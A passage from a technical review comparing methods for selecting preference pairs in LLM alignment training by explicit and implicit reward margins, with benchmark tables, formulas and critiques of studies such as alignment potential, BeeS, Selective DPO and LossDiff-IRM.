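Reward models benefited more from the selection. Here are their accuracies on RewardBench, in percent.

| Dataset | Total, lowest 10% | Total, full | Total, random | Reasoning, lowest 10% | Reasoning, full | Reasoning, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 70.1 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 78.1 | 71.9 | 61.4 | 83.5 | 63.4 |
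| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 73.9 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 70.6 | 68.9 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 75.6 | 73.9 | 69.9 | 77.2 | 75.6 |

Training on the selected pairs gives a higher total score than training on random pairs for all four datasets, by 1.3 to 4.0 points, but training on the full dataset scores higher still for three of the four. Qi and colleagues say that their method beats the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases. In their results, it is ahead in 11 of 20 comparisons (55%), counting the total and the four benchmark categories for each dataset.

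The ranking also depends on how much weight the reasoning category gets, because the reported totals are not plain averages of the four categories. If each category counted equally, the selected pairs would beat the full dataset on every dataset except Skywork. Their clearest advantage is in the harder chat category, where two responses can look similar. On Skywork, they scored 77.9% in that category, compared with 68.9% for the full dataset and 64.3% for random pairs.

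Reasoning accuracy on Skywork fell from 83.5% with the full dataset to 61.4% with the selected pairs. Most of that drop probably comes from using less data, since random pairs reached only 63.4%. On RLHFlow, however, random pairs scored nearly as well as the full dataset, while the selected pairs scored almost six points lower than the random ones. The selector may already have separated most reasoning pairs correctly, in which case the method would have left them out. Razin and colleagues' finding that implicit rewards do well on mathematics and code makes this plausible, but the accuracies alone aren't enough to confirm it.

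### Length and the choice of selector

Since an implicit reward is a sum over tokens, the method might just be favoring long responses. In Skywork, the selected responses are about 7% longer than average: chosen responses have 2,198 tokens, compared with an average of 2,057, and rejected responses have 2,506, compared with 2,337. To test whether length explained the results, Qi and colleagues trained reward models on two alternative selections of the same size.

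| Skywork selection | RewardBench total |
|---|---|
| Lowest implicit margins | 75.9 |
| Lowest margins after dividing rewards by length | 74.2 |
| Longest pairs | 73.0 |
| Random pairs | 71.9 |

Choosing the longest pairs produced just over a quarter of the method's gain over random pairs, even though it favors length much more strongly than choosing by margin does. Dividing each reward by the length of its response preserved more than half of the gain. Length therefore explains at most part of the method's success with reward models. These controls don't cover DPO, where the UltraFeedback result gives more reason to suspect that length contributes to the gain.

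The researchers also selected pairs using margins from Gemma 2 and Tulu 3 models instead of Llama 3. With the Skywork data, these selectors gave totals of 74.9% and 75.0%, about one point below the Llama 3 selector. The Gemma selector used the same aligned model that they then trained as a reward model, so matching the selector to the model being trained brought no advantage.

The similar accuracies suggest that the method doesn't depend on one particular selector. Qi and colleagues also infer from them that pairs difficult for one model are generally difficult for all, but the accuracies don't prove this, because different subsets can be equally good to train on. The researchers describe their results on HH, which has human labels, as competitive.

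### Evidence against difficult pairs

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) ranks pairs in nearly the same way but reaches the opposite conclusion. It measures a pair's difficulty by its DPO loss on a model that wasn't trained on that pair. The loss is −log σ(Δ), so the pairs with the highest loss have the lowest signed margins. Training on such pairs from UltraFeedback lowered the win rate by 9.4% across four models.

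Qi and colleagues included the method from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, which keeps easier pairs, among their baselines. It never beat random selection, with length-controlled win rates of 16.6% to 18.1%. However, they describe the method as choosing pairs with large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which differs from the paper's loss criterion, so their baseline may not be a faithful test of the original method.

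Deng and colleagues' results are even harder to reconcile with the success of the lowest 10%. On UltraFeedback, they found that training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins worked far worse than training on random pairs. Qi and colleagues selected the pairs with the lowest signed margins from the same dataset and got slightly better results than with random pairs. The studies used different selectors, target models and subset sizes, and neither compared the most negative pairs with near-zero ones under the other's conditions.

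Pairs with small explicit margins have also done badly under DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference in ratings and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 5,000 pairs from each. With smaller differences, win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were lower and the policy's own margins grew more slowly.

Label noise is one possible reason why pairs with small margins do badly. Djuhera and colleagues argue that nearly tied pairs also give the policy conflicting gradients. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to isolate difficulty by assuming access to a perfect reward model. Easier pairs still gave better results for reward models, DPO and a reinforcement-learning method, especially with smaller base models. This makes it less likely that errors in measuring the margin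 are the only problem. The finding concerns explicit margins, though, and a policy's likelihoods may easily separate a pair that a perfect reward model scores almost equally.

### Using close pairs without comparing the responses

Another possible cause is likelihood displacement, in which DPO widens the margin while making both responses less likely. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* suggests that pairs of similar responses are especially prone to this, because small differences between them can make the gradients unstable.

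The paper proposes MixDPO, which trains on the easier pairs with DPO, starting with the largest rating differences. It then switches to supervised fine-tuning for the 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with a difference below 0.5. For these pairs, the loss is the chosen response's average negative log-likelihood per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

The rejected response doesn't appear in this loss, so training raises the chosen response's likelihood directly. A reversed label also does less damage than under DPO, because the model imitates a response almost as good as the better one.

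In the researchers' experiments, MixDPO beat DPO and several of its variants, with the largest gains in length-controlled win rate. They say the supervised phase counteracts DPO's tendency to produce overly long answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra supervised training of any kind, whether the responses come from close or easy pairs.

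## Can explicit and implicit margins be combined to choose pairs?

Developers keep pairs with large margins mostly because their labels are more likely to be right, and pairs with small margins because the model still has more to learn from them. Every pair has both an explicit and an implicit margin, so developers can combine the two into one score. Huang and colleagues' alignment potential score favors pairs with a large explicit margin and a small implicit one. Deng and colleagues' BeeS method favors pairs in which both margins are large.

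### Alignment potential

The explicit and implicit margins are equal once a policy reaches the optimum of the KL-regularized objective. Before that, the difference between them measures how far the policy still has to go on a pair. With $m$ for the signed explicit margin and Δ for the signed implicit one, Huang and colleagues start from the distance

$$M_1 = |m - \Delta|$$

and then change it twice. The first change removes the absolute value:

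$$M_+ = m - \Delta$$

Suppose a pair has an explicit margin of 1, but the policy already gives it an implicit margin of 5. The distance between them is 4, so $M_1$ would rank the pair fairly high. But DPO and SimPO only push the implicit margin up, so training on this pair would take the policy further from the target. $M_+$ is −4, which puts the pair near the bottom of the ranking.

The second change deals with errors by the reward model. $M_+$ is largest when the reward model strongly prefers the chosen response and the policy strongly prefers the rejected one. If the policy is wrong, it has a lot to learn from the pair. If the reward model is wrong, training teaches the policy a mistake. To avoid such pairs, Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of each margin, which gives the alignment potential:

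$$M_{AP} = |m| - |\Delta|$$

The paper's example is a pair with an explicit margin of 6.2 and an implicit margin of −5.5. The prompt contains a plot summary of the film *Zulu Dawn*, the question of what Zulu soldiers are called, and an instruction to output "No answer" if the question is unanswerable. The summary doesn't give the name. One response was "Impis", and the other stated that the name was missing and gave no answer. ArmoRM, the reward model that labeled the dataset, scored the first response 11.2 and the second 5.0, so the wrong answer became the chosen response. The policy's implicit rewards were −8.9 for the first and −3.4 for the second.

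| Score | Calculation | Result | Compared with the dataset's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_+$ | 6.2 − (−5.5) | 11.7 | Nearly seven times as high |
| $M_{AP}$ | 6.2 − 5.5 | 0.7 | Lower (the average is about 1.3) |

To test this beyond one example, the researchers selected the top 10% of pairs by each score and had GPT-4 judge a sample of 1,000. In both a Gemma and a Llama dataset, GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's labels notably more often on the pairs with high alignment potential. This suggests that pairs on which the reward model and the policy strongly disagree are more likely than others to be mislabeled.

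However, taking absolute values also removes pairs on which the policy is confidently wrong and the label is right. Suppose that, for the two answers that recommend different doses of a drug, the reward model correctly prefers the safe dose by 6.2 and the policy prefers the dangerous one by 5.5. The alignment potential is again 0.7. The policy could learn more from this pair than from most others, but a filter would drop it together with the Zulu pair. No formula that uses only the two margins can separate these pairs, because their margins are identical. A developer would need a third judge for pairs on which the reward model and the policy strongly disagree.

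The Zulu example is also weak evidence that the policy knew the right answer. The implicit rewards here are based on the average log-likelihood per token. In a full sentence, many tokens are easy to predict from the ones before them, which raises the average, but a one-word answer has few or no such tokens. In another of the researchers' examples, the prompt asks whether Tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same. The chosen response, "0 (False)" with an explanation, had an implicit reward of −1.4, while the rejected response, just "1", had −7.7. In both pairs the policy favored the longer response, whether or not the reward model preferred it.

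### The score in practice

DPO's implicit margins are all zero before training, so Huang and colleagues compute the implicit margin from SimPO's reward instead. They describe this reward as a length-normalized version of DPO's, with a reference policy that gives every token the same probability. But the equality at the optimum doesn't survive the division by length. For a policy that has reached the optimum with such a reference policy, the SimPO margin is

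$$\frac{r(x,y_w) - \beta \log Z(x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{r(x,y_l) - \beta \log Z(x)}{|y_l|}$$

The term with $Z(x)$, which cancels in DPO, now cancels only if the two responses have the same length. Even then, the result is the explicit margin divided by that length. The practical score is therefore a rule of thumb for finding pairs with a clear gap in the reward model's scores but not in the policy's average likelihoods, rather than a measure of distance to a known target.

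The two margins also have different scales. The researchers divide each by its standard deviation across the dataset and give the implicit margin a weight, α:

$$M_{AP} = \frac{|m|}{s_r} - \alpha\,\frac{|\ell_w - \ell_l|}{s_\pi}$$

Here $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the average log-likelihoods per token, and $s_r$ and $s_\pi$ are the standard deviations of the two absolute margins. The score ranks pairs from largest to smallest explicit margin when α is close to zero, and from smallest to largest implicit margin when α is very large.

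Huang and colleagues considered values of α from 0.25 to 5 and used 2.5 for both datasets that ArmoRM had labeled. At 2.5, an increase of one standard deviation in the implicit margin cancels an increase of 2.5 standard deviations in the explicit margin, so the score depends more on the implicit margin than the simple formula suggests. For example, the Tabasco pair has an explicit margin of 6.9 and an implicit margin of 6.3, so it scores 0.6 under the simple formula. A third pair, with two nearly identical replies to an invitation to play a game, has absolute margins of 0.7 and 0.8, so it scores −0.1. With α = 2.5, the game pair ranks far above the Tabasco pair if both margins have the same standard deviation.

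The researchers list the need to tune this weight as a limitation. Tuning also complicates comparisons with the single margins, which have no such weight.

### The top 40% of pairs

Huang and colleagues tested alignment potential on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B. They used two existing datasets of UltraFeedback prompts with responses sampled from language models and labeled by ArmoRM. They selected 40% of the pairs in each dataset, about 24,000, in four ways: by alignment potential, by largest explicit margin, by smallest implicit margin and at random. They trained the models on each subset for one pass with SimPO.

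Alignment potential gave the best results on every benchmark with both models. It beat random selection on the two models by 2.5 and 6.2 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. If the questions are independent, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3 points on Arena-Hard. The smaller gains could be due to chance, but it is less likely that all four are.

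The ranking stayed the same for Llama when the labels came from PairRM, another reward model, and for Gemma when DPO replaced SimPO. The DPO result separates the effect of the selection rule from that of the training loss. At the start of training, SimPO gives a large gradient weight to pairs with small implicit margins, which the rule also favors, while DPO gives all pairs the same weight.

All four subsets were the same size, so this experiment compares ways of selecting pairs. It doesn't test whether the selected 40% is better than the full dataset.

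### Why larger gaps might speed up training

Huang and colleagues also prove that choosing the pairs with the largest gaps can make DPO converge more than twice as fast as choosing pairs at random. They assume a tabular policy, which stores a separate number θ for every response, and a uniform reference policy. The error on a response is βθ minus its true reward. At the optimum, all responses to a prompt have the same error, so the variance of the errors measures how far the policy is from the optimum. For a single prompt with $n$ possible responses, the proof works like this:

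1. Training on a pair moves the errors of its two responses toward each other. With the best learning rate, both errors become their average.
2. This lowers the variance by the squared difference between the two errors, divided by $2n$.
3. For a random pair, the squared difference is on average twice the variance, so a step removes a fraction $1/n$ of the variance.
4. The pair with the largest $M_1$ consists of the responses with the highest and the lowest error. Their squared difference is at least four times the variance, so a step removes at least $2/n$.

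With ten responses, a random step removes 10% of the variance on average, and a chosen step removes at least 20%. Reducing the policy's distance from the optimum to 1% of its initial value takes about 87 random steps, but at most about 41 chosen ones. In the researchers' simulations, also with ten responses, random selection took about six times as many steps as choosing the pairs.

The theorem is much less informative about language models. Training a tabular policy on one pair leaves the numbers for all other responses unchanged, but a language model uses the same parameters for every response. The proof also covers a method that chooses a new pair after every step, while the top-40% experiment scored all pairs once before training. The best learning rate in the proof depends on the true rewards, which developers don't have.

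The theorem differs from practice mainly in using $M_1$ with the true reward, so a disagreement always means that the policy is wrong. Its labels are also exact preference probabilities rather than single votes, so training can lower a margin that has become too large. With a perfect reward, the absolute values in $M_{AP}$ would hide some of the policy's errors. If the true margin is 0.5 and the policy's is −0.5, $M_1$ is 1 but $M_{AP}$ is 0, even though the policy ranks the two responses in the wrong order. The absolute values protect the practical score from noisy labels, but they also remove some of the pairs that make the theoretical version fast.

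### Multiplying probabilities

Deng and colleagues had found that neither kind of margin was reliable on every dataset. BeeS combines them through a method that the researchers call Bayesian aggregation. They get the explicit margin from the Skywork reward model and the implicit margin from their small DPO-trained Llama, and both margins are signed. The method has four steps:

1. Clip each margin to a range from a lower limit $L$ to an upper limit $U$, so that a few extreme values can't dominate. $L$ is −2, and $U$ lies near the top of the distribution, where only a few pairs remain.
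2. Convert each clipped margin into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{m - L}{U - L}$$

3. Treat the two numbers as probabilities that the label is right, and combine them:

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

4. Keep the pairs with the highest $P$.

If $U$ is 8, BeeS converts a margin of 0 into 0.2, a margin of 3 into 0.5 and a margin of 7 into 0.9. These numbers are more useful for ranking pairs than for estimating how many labels are wrong. They aren't realistic probabilities, since they change with $U$, and the Bradley–Terry model converts margins of 0 and 3 into 0.5 and 0.95.

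The formula in step 3 is equivalent to multiplying the two scorers' odds. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 correspond to odds of 9 and 1.5. Their product is 13.5, which is a probability of 0.93, so a second scorer that mildly supports the label raises the result a little. If the second scorer gives 0.1 instead, its odds are 1/9 and the product is 1, which is a probability of 0.5, so the two scorers cancel out.

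If either margin is −2 or lower, its probability is zero, and so are its odds. Multiplying zero by any finite odds gives zero, so the pair goes to the bottom of the ranking for any value of the other margin below $U$. If the other margin is at or above $U$, its probability is 1 and the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

An earlier version of the study also tried adding the margins, which lets one very large margin make up for a bad one. For example, a pair with margins of 12 and −3 has a sum of 9 and ranks above a pair with margins of 4 and 4, whose sum is 8. Multiplication with $U$ = 8 gives the second pair a score of 0.69. The first pair falls into the undefined case, but it would score zero if its larger margin were just below 8 instead of 12.

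Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama on three datasets, using 2,000 pairs. The two rules made a large difference on one of the datasets. The numbers are win rates judged by GPT-4.

| Selection | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied probabilities | 83.25 | 87.25 | 90.68 |
| Added margins | 63.75 | 85.25 | 91.55 |
| Largest explicit margins | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
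| Largest implicit margins | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |

On TL;DR, multiplying the two margins scored 17 points higher than using the explicit margin alone, even though the implicit margin alone had done worse than random selection. A large implicit margin was a poor indicator of quality there, but a small or negative one could still have helped identify bad pairs among those with large explicit margins. On HH, the combination scored five points lower than the implicit margin alone, because the explicit margin was less reliable and could rule out good pairs. On UltraFeedback, all four methods performed about equally well.

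### The independence assumption

Multiplying the odds is correct only if the two scorers' errors are independent given whether the label is right. Otherwise the formula counts the same evidence twice. Suppose both scorers give a pair 0.9 only because they favor long answers and the chosen response is longer. The formula gives 0.988, although the second score adds no new evidence. The pair would rank just above one with scores of 0.95 and 0.8 from separate evidence, which combine to 0.987.

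The formula also assumes that a label is as likely to be wrong as right before anyone looks at the margins. This matters less, because if most labels are right, all the combined odds are off by the same factor and the ranking stays the same.

Deng and colleagues found very little correlation between the explicit and implicit margins, which seems to support the assumption that their errors are independent but doesn't establish it. If both margins were good at separating right labels from wrong ones, they would correlate somewhat across a dataset containing both kinds of label, even with independent errors. A correlation close to zero could therefore also mean that at least one margin is a poor indicator of whether a label is right. To test the assumption, researchers would need reliable labels for a sample of pairs to check whether the two margins are wrong on the same pairs.

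The scorers learn from somewhat different data. The small Llama learned its preferences from 2,000 pairs in the dataset it then scored, so it may have picked up the dataset's systematic labeling errors. Skywork is less likely to have the same errors if its training data contain different ones.

### Results with a tenth of the data

Deng and colleagues then selected 6,000 pairs, about 10% of UltraFeedback, and trained larger models with DPO. They used the original dataset and versions of it with new responses sampled from Llama 3 Instruct or Mistral Instruct. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The "better single margin" is whichever margin, explicit or implicit, worked better in that row.

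| Model and responses | BeeS | Better single margin | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base, original | 19.5 | 19.3 (implicit) | 12.3 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, original | 28.3 | 29.7 (implicit) | 22.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3 8B base, Llama | 21.7 | 21.1 (explicit) | 11.6 | 19.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Llama | 36.4 | 35.1 (explicit) | 31.5 | 32.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Mistral | 26.0 | – | 19.4 | 18.0 |

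BeeS beat random selection by about 5 to 10 points in all five rows, which is strong evidence that the margins contain useful information. It beat the better single margin by at most 1.3 points and did worse than it in one row, but it beat the worse single margin by 2 to 3 points every time. The implicit margin worked better on the original responses and the explicit margin on Llama's own, so the main benefit of BeeS is that developers don't have to guess which one to use.

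The multiplication rule made little difference in these tests. Adding the margins instead gave length-controlled win rates within 1.5 points of BeeS in all four Llama cases, though it was 2.4 points behind on Mistral.

Deng and colleagues report gains of 3 to 8 points over the full dataset for their models, including the Qwen models added in the later version of the study. One exception is the Llama 3 Instruct model trained on the original responses. Its raw win rate was 1.9 points higher with BeeS than with the full dataset, but its length-controlled win rate was slightly lower.

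The eight-point gain on Mistral comes largely from response length. Training on the full dataset taught the model to add many web links to its answers, apparently to make them look more credible, and its responses became more than two and a half times as long as those of the BeeS model. The length-controlled score penalizes the extra length, and the gain in raw win rate was only 1.8 points. Avoiding pointless links is a real improvement, but it doesn't mean the answers were eight points better in other ways.

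With IPO, KTO or SLiC as the preference loss in place of DPO, training the Llama 3 base model on the selected pairs also beat training it on the full dataset. The gains under IPO were more than 12 points. Each result again comes from a single run.

### When both margins are large

Alignment potential and BeeS disagree most on pairs whose explicit and implicit margins are both large. The table applies both rules to the three pairs from Huang and colleagues and to an invented fourth pair on which the policy has no preference. It uses the simple formula for alignment potential and sets $U$ to 8 for both margins in BeeS.

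| Pair | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Alignment potential | BeeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabasco sauce | 6.9 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| Zulu soldiers | 6.2 | −5.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Game invitation | 0.7 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| Invented pair | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 | 0.67 |

The Tabasco pair has nearly the maximum BeeS score, because both scorers strongly support its label. Its alignment potential is below average, because the policy already separates the two responses about as clearly as the reward model does. The invented pair has very high alignment potential but only a moderate BeeS score because the implicit margin doesn't support its label. Both rules give low scores to the game pair, which has two small margins, and to the mislabeled Zulu pair. BeeS would also reject the pair of drug doses if its selector confidently preferred the dangerous dose.

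The contrast is partly artificial, because the two methods compute the implicit margin from different models. Huang and colleagues use the target model itself, so a large margin suggests that the target has little left to learn from the pair. Deng and colleagues use a small stand-in trained on 2,000 other pairs. A large margin from the stand-in mainly shows that it ranks the two responses as the label does, not whether the target already does so. The Tabasco pair could therefore be a reliable example for one target and redundant for another.

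The methods still differ in how they treat a large implicit margin, which counts against keeping a pair in alignment potential but in favor of keeping it in BeeS. The influence estimates by Zhang and colleagues support BeeS here, since pairs with larger implicit margins on the target model tended to help more, although that model had already been trained on the pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also combine several scores, but all of them come from the target model and take less compute than influence. Each score correlates positively with influence but makes different errors, so combining them can cancel some of those errors. They report better alignment from less data across several benchmarks and model families. This suggests that a useful second score doesn't have to come from a reward model, as long as its errors differ from the first score's.

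## Why do studies disagree about which margins help?

Five studies choose training pairs at least partly by implicit margin, and their rules conflict. Two keep the highest margins, one keeps the lowest, one keeps the middle, and one favors margins close to zero. All five report gains. The table shows how their main experiments on policies differ.

| | Deng and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
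|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the implicit margin | Small Llama | Aligned Llama 3 | Copies of the target | The target | The target |
| Its preference training | DPO on 2,000 pairs | Complete | DPO on half the data, without the scored pair | One pass over the scored pairs | None |
| Sign | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Absolute |
| Implicit margins kept | Highest | Lowest | Highest | Middle | Closest to zero |
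| Second score | Large explicit margin | None | None | Middle loss difference | Large explicit margin |
| Share kept | 10% | 10% | 50% | 52–64% | 40% |
| Data | UltraFeedback, original and resampled | UltraFeedback, SHP, Skywork, RLHFlow | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback prompts, new responses |
| Target models | Llama, Mistral and Qwen, up to 14B | Tulu 3 8B | Mistral, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, 7B–9B | Llama and Qwen 8B, Pythia 410M–2.8B | Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B |
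| Compared with | All pairs, random pairs, single margins | All pairs, random pairs, other selectors | All pairs, other losses | All pairs, random pairs, explicit margins, other selectors | Random pairs, single margins |

Suppose one selector ranked a whole dataset by signed margin. Qi and colleagues would keep the tenth with the lowest margins. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* recommends the upper half, and Deng and colleagues would take most of their pairs from near the top. Zhang and colleagues would drop the lowest and highest tenths, then apply their second score to the rest. Three of the four rules therefore reject the lowest margins, but the papers give different reasons.

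The studies may not actually disagree about the highest margins. The small Llama had not trained on most of the pairs it scored, so a very high margin shows that it can detect a preference in new text. The target model in Zhang and colleagues' method has just trained on every pair it scores, so its highest margins may belong to pairs it has memorized.

### Three meanings of "small"

A small implicit margin can describe an undecided policy, a pair that an aligned model finds hard, or a label that the model rejects.

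Huang and colleagues score pairs before preference training, so a margin near zero means that the policy still has a preference to learn. An aligned selector has already learned from preferences, so a margin near zero means that it still can't separate the responses. The difference between them may be subtle or unimportant. A signed ranking also treats a margin of −5 as "small", but a margin that negative probably means that either the selector or the label is wrong.

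This removes the conflict between Huang and colleagues and the studies that reject pairs with low signed margins. A pair can have a margin near zero before training and a large positive one afterwards, so both rules could keep it. Qi and colleagues still disagree with the others, because they keep the pairs that the others most want to remove.

Their comparison with random selection gives little evidence of why any one method works, because methods with very different aims all did better than random. In their reward-model experiments, all four selection methods beat the random sample on all four datasets. One was the baseline that favors easier pairs, which beat random selection by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Two others came from work on instruction data, which has no preference pairs and therefore no margins.

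### Pairs beyond a model's capacity

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* argues that training on a correctly labeled pair does harm when the pair is too difficult for the model. Its first measure of difficulty is the learned step, the point in training after which the implicit margin on a held-out pair stays above 0.4. The researchers followed 300 test pairs through 40 training runs, ten for each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models learned to separate the pairs in much the same order, even when the training data and random seed changed.

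Checking every pair after every update is expensive, so the researchers use a cheaper measure for whole datasets:

1. Split the dataset into random halves and train one copy of the target on each half with DPO.
2. Compute each pair's DPO loss on the copy that did not train on it.
3. Repeat this with two more random splits and average the three losses.

This validation loss correlated with the learned step at 0.92 to 0.93, so the "easy" pairs in this study are essentially those with high held-out margins.

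Models did better when trained only on the easier pairs. Shuffling those pairs worked about as well as presenting them from easy to difficult, which suggests that leaving out the difficult pairs matters more than the order. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues tested CurriDPO, which orders pairs by explicit margin, it did slightly worse on AlpacaEval than ordinary training on all pairs, with both Llama and Qwen.

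Selective DPO applies this finding by keeping the easiest half of UltraFeedback and training on it from easy to difficult. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with and without length control.

| Training | Mistral 7B, controlled | Mistral 7B, raw | Llama 3 8B, controlled | Llama 3 8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 15.1 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| DPO, labels corrected by a reward model | 15.4 | 13.1 | 19.1 | 15.9 |
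| Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 24.9 | 25.3 |

The paper's headline gains of 9 to 16 points are in raw win rate. With length control, they are 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama, and the researchers acknowledge that the method favors longer responses. They also took the plain DPO results from the SimPO paper, so differences in training settings may contribute to the gains. However, easier pairs also did better in their own runs, where all versions used the same settings.

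The filter hurt performance in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Mistral scored 30.4% after plain DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the researchers also blame the removal of difficult mathematical pairs. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

### Too difficult, or just wrong?

The researchers tried to rule out label noise by reversing the labels of the 40% of pairs with the highest validation loss. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. But this test can detect label noise only if most of the labels in the group are wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing every label would leave 70% wrong.

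A better test of the noise explanation is to correct only the labels that conflict with the ArmoRM reward model's rankings. Doing so raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, far less than Selective DPO did. This is evidence against label noise being the whole explanation, provided ArmoRM detects the errors.

The paper's examples suggest that both explanations are right, for different parts of the ranking. They come from a smaller and cleaner collection, Argilla's mix of 7,000 pairs. Two of the three most difficult pairs have the wrong label. In one, the prompt asks only for punctuation, but the chosen response adds a long description of a ferry route, while the rejected one only punctuates the text. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, the labels are right but the tasks are demanding, such as adding a 15-digit number or translating Japanese into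 Filipino. Three examples at each level are too few to show how common either problem is.

The main evidence that model capacity matters comes from Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, trained on the Argilla pairs from easy to difficult. Win rates peaked after 64% of the pairs for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion model and 81% for the 14-billion model. The researchers conclude that larger models can learn from more difficult pairs.

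Label noise could produce the same pattern, because each model ranked the pairs with its own losses. Suppose 15% of the labels are wrong. A perfect ranking would put all the mislabeled pairs at the end, and performance would peak after 85% of the data. A weaker ranking might scatter them through the last 40%, so the damage would begin earlier. A larger model may be better at ranking mislabeled pairs last. The experiment changes both the model being trained and the model ranking the pairs, so it can't separate these two explanations.

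### Measuring what a pair contributes

Zhang and colleagues rank pairs by influence, each pair's estimated effect on validation loss, rather than assuming that either easy or difficult pairs are best. They found that the middle third improved the model most steadily, and argue that the most extreme scores are the least trustworthy because the validation labels are imperfect.

Computing influence requires gradients for every pair. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 5,000 training pairs took about 10 hours on one GPU. The researchers therefore approximate it with a loss difference. They train a copy of the current model on the validation set and measure how much the DPO loss on a training pair falls:

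$$\text{LossDiff} = \ell(\theta) - \ell(\theta_{\text{val}})$$

If a pair's loss is 0.9 under the current model and 0.6 under the copy, its loss difference is 0.3. Learning from the validation set also helped with this pair, so the two probably pull the model in similar directions. The link to influence is exact enough when the copy is only one small gradient step away. If η is the learning rate, then

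$$\ell(\theta) - \ell(\theta_{\text{val}}) \approx \eta\, \nabla \ell(\theta)^\top \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\theta)$$

and the right-hand side is η times the pair's influence. In practice the copy trains for much longer than one step, which makes the loss difference a rougher guide.

The correlation between loss difference and influence reached 0.77 on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The implicit margin takes less compute to calculate but is less dependable. On the small Llama, its correlation with influence fell from 0.67 at an early checkpoint to 0.06 after five passes through the data. One reason is that a pair the model has learned well has a gradient weight close to zero, so it has almost no influence. The same high margin can therefore mark a useful pair early in training and an already learned pair later.

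Scoring the 5,000 pairs with both measures took about 5 minutes, which doesn't include training the two models. The final method, LossDiff-IRM (IRM stands for implicit reward margin), works as follows:

1. Train the target for one pass on all the training pairs.
2. Train a copy of it on the validation set.
3. Compute the loss difference and the implicit margin of each training pair.
4. For the 8-billion-parameter models, keep the middle 80% by each score. A pair must pass both filters, which leaves 64% of the data.
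5. Retrain the target on the remaining pairs for two passes.

At the first checkpoint, the overlap between these selections and those based on exact influence was 0.77 to 0.78, where 1 means that the smaller selection lies entirely inside the larger. Some of this overlap is expected by chance because the selections are large. Even when the margin's correlation with influence had fallen to 0.06, its selection still had an overlap of 0.55. Comparing results after training is a more useful check. On a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, exact influence and the approximation gave win rates within 1.3 points of each other on three benchmarks.

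### Selected and dropped pairs

The table shows AlpacaEval win rates after DPO on UltraFeedback. Qwen3-32B, instructed to ignore length, compares each trained model with the same model before preference training. A win rate of 87% here is therefore not comparable with Selective DPO's 27% against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.41 | 63.85 |
| Random 64% | 75.93 | 64.12 |
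| Largest GPT-4 score margins, 64% | 81.09 | 63.81 |
| Largest reward-model margins, 64% | 83.76 | 69.35 |
| LossDiff-IRM, 64% | 87.08 | 71.52 |
| Pairs dropped by LossDiff-IRM | 61.15 | 58.33 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 11.42% (8.8 percentage points) over training on all pairs for Llama across four benchmarks. Filtering only for large reward-model margins achieved well over half of the AlpacaEval gain on both models, so these results also give some support to large explicit margins.

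The dropped pairs are clearly worse than ordinary ones. Their number doesn't explain the low score, because training Llama on the validation set alone gave 73.26% with only about 12,200 pairs, against roughly 17,600 dropped ones. However, the dropped pairs come from both ends of two rankings, so their poor result doesn't show that pairs with the highest margins are harmful. The damage could come entirely from pairs with low margins or low loss differences. The researchers also tried stricter and looser thresholds, but always cut the same share from both ends. Dropping only the lowest tenth would be a simple way to test whether the top needs cutting.

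Choosing the middle 80% of pairs by implicit margin alone gave win rates of 77.25% for Llama and 63.88% for Qwen, no better than using all pairs. Selecting by loss difference alone gave 84.36% and 68.10%. On the smaller Pythia models, the margin did help by itself, for example raising the 1.4-billion-parameter version's win rate from 66.17% to 74.41%. Most of the method's success on the larger models comes from the loss difference, so those results are weak evidence that middle margins help.

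The selection also helped when 40% of the validation labels were reversed, which cancels most of their signal. Llama scored 80.37% and Qwen 68.35%, both higher than with training on all pairs, though Llama lost most of its gain.

### A head-to-head comparison

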